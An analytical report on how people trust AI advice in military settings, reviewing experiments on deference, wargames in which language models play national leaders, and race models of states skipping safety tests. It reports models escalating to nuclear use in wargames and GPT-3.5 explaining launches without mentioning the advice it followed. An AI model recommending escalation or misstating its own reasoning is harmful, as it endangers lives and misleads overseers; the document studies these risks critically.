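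The researchers tested the cadets only once and could not randomly assign some to go without training, so the study can't show that training caused the difference. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the evidence. Horowitz said more cautiously in the article that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

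### When people cannot check

Deference was far higher in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), where participants could not check the AI's advice. In a simulated drone war, they saw eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

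In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants changed their identification in 58% of the rounds where the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, with 423 people online, they changed it in 67% of such rounds, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Over the whole game, accuracy fell about half as much, because the robot agreed with participants in the other half of the rounds and they then almost always kept their answers.

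The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. A humanlike manner made little difference, since people deferred in 65% of disagreements even to the plainest machine, which showed its answer in a text box. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who deferred.

Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't easily discover that the advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble how armed forces identify targets, and an army would normally notice in testing that a system's advice was random. The lack of feedback is more realistic, since targeting officers may not get any either.

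### A nuclear warning

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a satellite warning in 1983, knew something about how the satellites could fail. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false alarm from a neural network could be devastating because the network's decisions are so hard to explain. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's.

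Participants went through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk. Two of the three groups also saw an assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, that put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. One of these groups had seen the AI perform reliably in all four earlier crises, and the other had seen it make one glaring error.

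In the group with the reliable AI, 11 of 35 people (31.4%) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) in the group without an AI and 4 of 44 (9.1%) in the group that had seen the AI fail. The main result therefore depends on a difference of eight people between the first two groups. Most participants had no relevant expertise.

The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that the participants could read, so it gave them no new facts. But participants who had seen it perform well four times had some reason to think it could interpret the indicators better than they could. Tao concedes that the participants might also have followed a human expert with the same record, which the experiment could not test because it had no group with a human adviser.

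A single failure was enough to stop people deferring to the AI, just as seeing a model make mistakes made people less willing to use it in the algorithm-aversion studies. But the final crisis tested only a false warning, so someone who ignored every warning from the AI would have looked perfectly calibrated. The experiment would have needed another crisis, in which the AI correctly detected an attack that was hard for people to see, to show whether the early failure made people more discerning or just more distrustful.

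Tao also gave the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models now several generations old. Neither launched in the final crisis without AI advice. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation didn't mention the advice and described the indicators themselves as alarming. Ten runs of an old model are weak evidence about current ones, but the result is a reason for caution about using one AI to check another, because the second may not be an independent check if it sees the first one's answer.

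### Is it the machine or the advice?

Some of this deference may not be specific to machines, since people also change their minds when a colleague disagrees. The aircraft experiments included human advisers and found only modest differences between them and the AI advisers. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *Robots in the moral loop*, after 62 American military cadets had spent three months doing command exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

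At the end, each cadet faced an imagined war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. About six million people would die if the cadet spared every civilian, compared with four million if the cadet sacrificed them all. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant (48%). When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

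Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they distrusted it on moral questions, including one who said, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot group changed their answers as often as the others. A dilemma like this has no agreed correct answer, so the experiment can measure whether advice influenced the cadets but not whether it led them into error. It's hard to tell how much of the change the advice caused, because no group answered twice without advice. And with so few cadets, Tossell and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the robot's influence and the human's.

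Even if people defer about equally to AI and human analysts, AI can do more damage, because a flaw in widely used software can mislead every office that has it, not just the one office an analyst with poor judgment would mislead. People may also feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes cadets playing drone operators with support from an aggressive or a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either version was helping. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, a similar feeling was associated with more errors.

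### Soldiers who trusted the machine too little

For *Black Box Warfare*, the most realistic of these studies, researchers built a close copy of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than deference, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the AI's output reduced this aversion.

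The reports of 20-second approvals with the Lavender system don't necessarily contradict this. Lavender's reviewers were reportedly allowed to skip the evidence, and a soldier who distrusted the software might still approve its list because superiors want targets. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the way the army used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. On either account, individual soldiers' trust in the software was not the most important factor.

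A soldier could also trust the software and believe the target is genuine, but refuse the strike because it would kill too many civilians. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be aversion to killing bystanders.

### How both tendencies can be real

A little arithmetic shows how the same behaviour can count as overreliance or as aversion. Suppose that a person identifies aircraft correctly with probability p and an AI does so with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the person is

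p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

which is more than one-half only if p is greater than q. The person should therefore give way whenever the AI is more accurate, and otherwise never.

Whether participants in the nine-country survey deferred to AI too much or too little depends on whether they are judged by what the experimenters told them about the AI or by how accurate it really was. The average participant got 53% of the practice images right. If they believed that a "well-tested" AI was right 80% of the time, they should have put their own chance of being right in any disagreement at only 22%, and switched to the AI's answer every time. Participants actually switched in about half of disagreements, which by this standard is aversion. But the AI was right only 50% of the time, so the average participant should never have switched, and by that standard they were overreliant.

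Outside a laboratory, people rarely know either probability. The experiments suggest that they instead defer to the AI when the task is hard, when they are unsure of their first answer, and when they have never seen it fail. They resist its advice when they are confident or have just seen it make a mistake, and perhaps when it advises them to do harm. Holbrook's participants were more willing to change an identification from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy.

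Most of these are reasonable cues, but they can mislead. Four good forecasts are very little evidence of how well a machine would judge a nuclear attack. A good record can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People are also especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

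The same paper notes that language models give fluent explanations, which make their advice more credible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a civilian study in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model that the researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it most pasted in whole paragraphs, skipped reading the task properly, and accepted false information even when they hesitated over it. The American analyst who passed on a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship's cargo may have done something similar. Among the national security experiments, the aircraft test gave people a one-line recommendation, and Tao controlled the supposed language model's output, so neither shows what happens when an analyst can question a chatbot and get a persuasive reply.

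### What carries over to real operations

Participants' decisions in these experiments could not kill anyone or lead to the loss of a job, but it is hard to say which way that biases the results. Tao suggests that real decision-makers might be more vigilant because the stakes are higher, and that senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. On the other hand, real decision-makers would be under far more stress, and might face thousands of indicators instead of 25 and have had years of good experience with the system.

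The use of civilians is a more definite problem. Horowitz and Kahn defended it by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. But in their later study, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Cadets are not a perfect substitute either, since they have little or no experience using such systems in war.

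Two features of the aircraft and drone tests probably make deference look rarer than it would be in practice. First, participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a targeting tool like Maven shows its candidates first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before seeing the AI's recommendation might reduce overtrust. If so, their own design already gave people some protection. Second, the advice was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a system that bad. With a system that errs in 2% of cases, officers would see a long run of correct answers before each mistake.

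The aircraft test also couldn't detect errors of omission, which were common in Skitka's experiment, because participants had no opportunity to act when the adviser was silent. It therefore couldn't measure whether analysts stop looking for threats that the software hasn't flagged.

For these reasons, the experiments are probably a better guide to which conditions raise or lower deference in real operations than to how often people defer. The experiments differ most from real operations in lacking a chain of command. Participants decided alone, with no colleague to object to the AI's recommendation and no commander waiting for a list of targets.

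## What do wargames show about taking advice from AI in a crisis?

Wargames can include features that the experiments on individuals lacked, such as teams that have to agree and a crisis that gets worse. Language models playing national leaders in these games often escalate, although how often depends heavily on the rules and the prompt. The games show much less about whether people would follow advice from an AI. In the few published games with human players, people mostly refused to let an AI fire weapons by itself. But no published game appears to have given teams bad advice from an AI and measured how often they followed it.

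News reports often fail to distinguish between two kinds of wargame. In a model-played game, language models act as governments, which shows what a model might recommend. In a human-played game, people have an AI adviser or command forces that use AI, which can show how much they rely on it. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider lists human players as a defining feature of a wargame. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagree with her. They expect people and AI to make many future decisions together.

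### Language models as national leaders

The U.S. military's early attempts to replace human wargame players with computer models led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons, according to research cited in a study by Schneider and others at Stanford.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames played entirely by language models. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, with a single model playing every country in each game. According to Discover, each country could make peaceful moves, such as building trade links, or escalate through steps such as cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear launch. All five models escalated in some form, in patterns the researchers found hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The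 study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, compared human experts with language models in the same wargame. It put 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, and one had fired on a helicopter. In the first move, teams set the rules for opening fire, including how much control to give a new AI defence system. In the second, they had to respond after that system had killed Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and simulated the discussions of six-person teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

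Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels, but all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models' responses can be more aggressive than people's, but their measure of aggression is loose. The actions it counts as aggressive include gathering foreign intelligence, preserving the status quo, and having a person choose each target and fire. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

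The simulated teams were also poor imitations of people. Their members rarely disagreed, and telling the model that every player was a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Margo Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that could mirror human decisions would capture how "weird" people are.

Models do not always escalate more than people. In a George Mason University exercise adapted from the Stanford game, GPT-4 was more reactive and defensive than the human team, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). This single exercise shows only that a model can be more cautious than a human team.

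### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

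At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Each model played 14 roles, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
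| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

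Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its roles in open-ended games and in all of its roles in games with a deadline. A tester who saw only the open-ended games might have judged the model safe. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

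### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's scoring rewarded the models for escalating. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In some prompts, a leader also read that the opportunity might not come again. A model trying to win under these rules would look hawkish whatever its other tendencies.

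Payne responds to the related criticism that basing the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960 might have primed the models to re-enact the Cold War. He notes that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, whichever side they played. This shows that the framing did not determine every choice, but it leaves open how often the models would have used nuclear weapons under different rules.

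A small test by League and Dawson suggests that a wargame's rules affect how AI players behave. The AI players represented two nuclear-armed states in a crisis over a border dispute. They could set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again when one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

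League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation in an essay for War on the Rocks, that models learn from writing that contains a lot of deterrence theory and few examples of de-escalation. League and Dawson think a few hundred games with one model could distinguish between these explanations.

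Even if the goals caused the finding, it is still relevant outside games, because a military staff asking an AI for options would normally give it a goal. Adding "avoid escalation" to the goals may not prevent escalation. Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often when its briefing included these priorities.

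A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model picked one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Each model chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of its answers.

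Part of the gap between this study and Payne's comes from the number of decisions in each of his games. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap to Payne's 95% probably comes from his scoring, his deadlines and the way each escalation provoked another, none of which a single multiple-choice question can reproduce.

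The benchmark also shows that the advice can be unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a threat could therefore ask again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of wargames that use language models, and asking repeatedly would be an easy way to do it.

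The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if an American team used one model to play both sides, its simulated opponent would be much more likely than its own adviser to propose nuclear threats or use, and the team could easily mistake that for evidence about the real North Korea.

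### When people control the AI

The Stanford game also tested how experts treat an AI weapon. Some teams read in their briefing that the defence system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, while others read 95–99%. The briefings also described the crew's training as either basic or thorough. Neither the accuracy figure nor the level of training significantly affected what the teams chose.

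This looks like poor calibration, because the less accurate system would make at least three times as many mistakes. But the game had only 48 teams. If half of them heard each accuracy figure, the game could easily have missed a difference of 25 percentage points between the two groups. Many teams may also have wanted a person to approve each shot however accurate the system was.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a Hoover wargame that the journalist Joshua Keating joined in 2025. Congressional staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. Their naval commander wanted to switch on an AI system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, Keating's team agreed on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop, and they did not change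 their minds as the crisis grew more dangerous.

These players did question the AI, which is evidence against the idea that people automatically hand control to a machine. But deciding in advance how much authority to give a system is different from deciding whether to believe a particular alert. In Keating's game, the script had the system malfunction and kill Americans anyway. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the president used the weapon whatever the teams had recommended. Neither account describes players facing a false alert that they could accept or reject. A team that insists on approving every shot might still approve whatever appears on the screen, as the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 may have done.

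Players may also give machines more autonomy for political reasons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a game in which human players changed how autonomously their systems operated to signal resolve to the other side. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. This was one game, but it suggests that a player's choice of autonomy level may be weak evidence of trust, since someone could switch to full autonomy to frighten an opponent while doubting that the system works.

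The need for speed can also push militaries to rely more on AI. After a cyber-defence wargame with executives from 14 technology firms, US Army officials began considering more autonomy for AI agents in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Some of those firms may have stood to benefit from that conclusion. The officials were also thinking about defending computer networks, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone than one involving a ship's guns.

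Other games that included AI were not designed to study trust. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game at RAND to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones. The rules set how well each vehicle performed, so the game could be used to explore tactics but not to test whether soldiers would rely on a faulty machine.

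### Their own AI and the opponent's

Players in the Stanford and Hoover games answered questions only about their own side's AI. The system was American in the published version and Chinese in Keating's, though the players in his session were Washington insiders. Comparing the two versions would show whether such people trust a system less when it is Chinese. It would not test asymmetric trust, because players in both versions judged an AI under their own side's command.

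The closest wargames have come to testing whether people trust their own side's AI more than a rival's is a set of crisis games run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS randomly varied what experienced players knew about how far a rival had integrated AI into its armed forces. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, found that gaps in intelligence about the rival's algorithms made escalation more likely, but only once a conflict was under way. People may therefore react badly to an unfamiliar AI on the other side. But because the games varied players' knowledge of the rival's AI, they can't show whether players would trust their own AI more when they knew as much about both. To test that, researchers would have to give players identical test records for both sides' systems and ask how far they would believe each one.

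### How much harm could bad advice do?

A model that tends to escalate is dangerous as an adviser only to the extent that people follow it. Suppose that people without advice would escalate in a share h of crises, and that an AI would recommend escalation in a share r of the same crises. When the two disagree, people switch to the AI's view with probability d, in either direction. The advice then changes the share of crises in which people escalate by

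d(r − h)

because it talks people into escalating in some crises and out of it in others. A hawkish adviser that everybody ignores changes nothing. An adviser more restrained than the people it serves makes them safer, and more so the more they defer to it.

Suppose people would escalate in 10% of crises and the AI would recommend escalating in 20%. In Tao's nuclear experiment, the AI with a good record seems to have changed the decision of about a quarter of the participants who would otherwise have held back. At that rate, people would escalate in 12.5% of crises. If they deferred to the AI two-thirds of the time, as the online volunteers did in the drone experiment, they would escalate in about 17%.

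No wargame has measured all three quantities together. Payne's games and the nuclear benchmark give estimates of r, but neither has a human baseline, so they cannot show whether the models are more hawkish than the people they might advise. Lamparth and colleagues compared human experts with models in the same crisis, but the experts never saw the models' recommendations. Jensen and colleagues list how people and models interact as a subject for future research.

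The formula also leaves out a subtler influence, because it applies only to advice that comes as a single recommendation. In the George Mason exercise, the AI produced a long list of proposals every turn, covering nearly every angle, while the human team concentrated on the few problems it thought most urgent. A leader could reject an AI's first choice and still pick something else from its list, without noticing what the list left out.

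A game could measure deference directly by giving only some teams an AI adviser and having it recommend escalation when the evidence did not justify it. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, describes experimental wargames with simplified rules that let researchers isolate a factor such as AI decision support. If bad advice raised the share of teams that escalated from 10% to 32%, roughly the effect that Tao's result implies, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 100 teams, half of them with the adviser. That is about twice as many teams as the Stanford game had.

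## Why might competition make a state examine its own AI less?

No wargame has directly tested whether rivalry makes a state careless about its own AI, so the argument that it does rests mostly on theory and the history of other weapons. The argument also tends to confuse two reasons a government might field an untested system. The government may know the system is dangerous but fear losing a race, or it may wrongly believe the system is safe and field it without any fear of losing. An outsider would see the same missing tests in both cases, but better information about the system would change only the mistaken government's mind.

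### Where the pressure comes from

A six-month trial adds visible delay and expense to a programme, while nobody sees the accident it prevents. Officials usually have to guess what a rival will gain in those six months, because that progress is secret, and an official who guesses too low will look negligent if the rival turns out to be ahead. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that the fear of falling behind could fulfil itself, with each country rushing out poorly tested AI because it expects others to deploy first. This pressure is usually greatest just before and during wars. It can also rest on a mistaken belief about a rival's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the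 atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Planners also tend to assess an enemy's weapons by what they could do if everything worked, but often start from the developer's promises when assessing their own. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American estimates in the Cold War rested partly on "worst case" judgments. The Soviets had a similar habit. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that they felt insecure even when they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

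The best-known result was the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode as an example of how a state that thinks it is behind takes more risks. The episode is good evidence that officials can badly overrate a rival. But the United States responded mainly by building more missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not show that the Air Force skipped tests to do so.

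Worst-case planning can discourage a state from testing its own AI, because a planner who assumes that an enemy's drone software works will see delay as dangerous. This does not by itself produce asymmetric trust, because the planner is accepting the enemy's software on thin evidence too. Trust would be asymmetric if the same planner worried that the enemy's software might start a war by accident but did not ask whether similar software at home might do so.

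Secrecy hides failures from people who might ask for more tests. The engineers on a classified programme know how often the system breaks, but most legislators and many of the officers who will use it do not. The rival's failures are also secret, so insiders may compare the two programmes knowing only their own side's problems, and conclude that they need to hurry.

Agencies and contractors usually gain when a system enters service, whatever the enemy is doing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than testing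 as fully as possible.

That deadline came from the budget process, not a foreign rival, so the Osprey shows that a programme can cut tests without any race between states. Rivalry may matter mostly because it gives people who already want to field a system a respectable argument for doing so. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020, "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Scharre adds that officials trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy may be reluctant to call AI immature, and that organisations under such pressure can distort their own view of a risk. When that happens, wanting to field the system has led them to trust it too much.

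### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the fear of losing into a simple mathematical model. They had in mind teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but the model fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has five variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
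| μ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | A team's safety precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

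Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. No team wants to change its choice when the gain and the cost are equal, so that se/μ = 1/n, which gives

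s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. When μ is 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster. Five bitter enemies choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution.

Knowledge changes these results, and often for the worse. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

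| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if a rival is close behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues adapted the model to two states developing a military technology and added luck. Their key variable is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so states stay careful. The researchers find that openness about capabilities makes a race safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. This suggests that states are likely to take more care in early, uncertain research than when they are close to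 success. Their example is nuclear physics, where American scientists published important results on fission until about 1940 and then began to conceal them. The outbreak of war in Europe could explain that change just as well.

Other models reach very different conclusions, partly because they assume different prizes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything, and a higher risk of shared catastrophe deters no one from deploying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead two rival countries to stop developing superintelligent AI. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology until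 it catches up, if the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable.

Most of this work models a catastrophe that would strike everyone. A targeting tool that mistakes a school for a naval building poses a different kind of danger, so the models are a better guide to the direction of competitive pressure than to its size. They also generally assume that competitors know the risks they are taking, so they can't explain misplaced trust.

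### Fear of losing and misplaced trust

A simpler example shows how the two causes differ. A state can test a new AI system or skip the tests, and its rival skips them. If the state tests, it wins with probability 0.4 and its system has a 0.02 risk of causing a disaster. If it skips, it wins with probability 0.6, but the risk is 0.2, the same as for the rival's system. As in the race model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The state's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth x, which is the same as 1 − e in the race model. The state can then expect

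testing: 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.8x = 0.392 + 0.48x

skipping: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8x = 0.48 + 0.32x

Testing is worthwhile for a state only if x, the value it places on a rival's victory, exceeds 0.55. Below that, the state will choose to skip the tests. This is not automation bias, because the state knows exactly how dangerous the machine is and considers losing worse than the extra risk.

Now suppose the state wrongly believes that its untested system has a risk of only 0.05. Skipping the test then appears to be worth 0.57 + 0.32x, and testing would seem better only if x exceeded 1.11. Since x cannot exceed 1, the state never tests, even if it does not care who wins.

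Part of this change comes from underrating untested AI in general, and part from favouring one's own:

| Risk the state believes untested AI carries | Testing seems to pay only if x exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% for both sides (the truth) | 0.55 |
| 5% for both sides | 0.94 |
| 5% for its own, 20% for the rival's | 1.11, so never |

With these invented numbers, general overconfidence removes most of the reason to test, and asymmetric trust removes the rest. A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry, because it believes that winning will protect everyone from the rival's dangerous AI.

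The two causes also need different remedies. Better relations with the rival would raise x and could lead the state that knows the risk to start testing. The mistaken state would not start testing for that reason. It needs someone to show it what its untested system is really like. At x = 1, it would start testing once it believed the risk was above 8%.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in roughly the position of a state that knows the risk. In an online game, 338 participants played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. Each round, they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize, but past unsafe choices raised the chance that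 the winner would lose all their earnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The screen showed players their accumulated risk, so they could choose unsafe development knowing the danger.

The researchers' main predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players tended to copy their rivals. If a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the link between race position and unsafe choices was barely significant in one (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

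This experiment supports the idea that people can take known risks because a rival is taking them. It can't show how much competition itself reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. The players were also risking their own small earnings, whereas officials who cut a test programme would rarely be among the people killed as a result.

### Why a state might test anyway

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives a reason to doubt the whole argument: "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws is a bad weapon, and commanders dislike giving up control over their forces. Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces.

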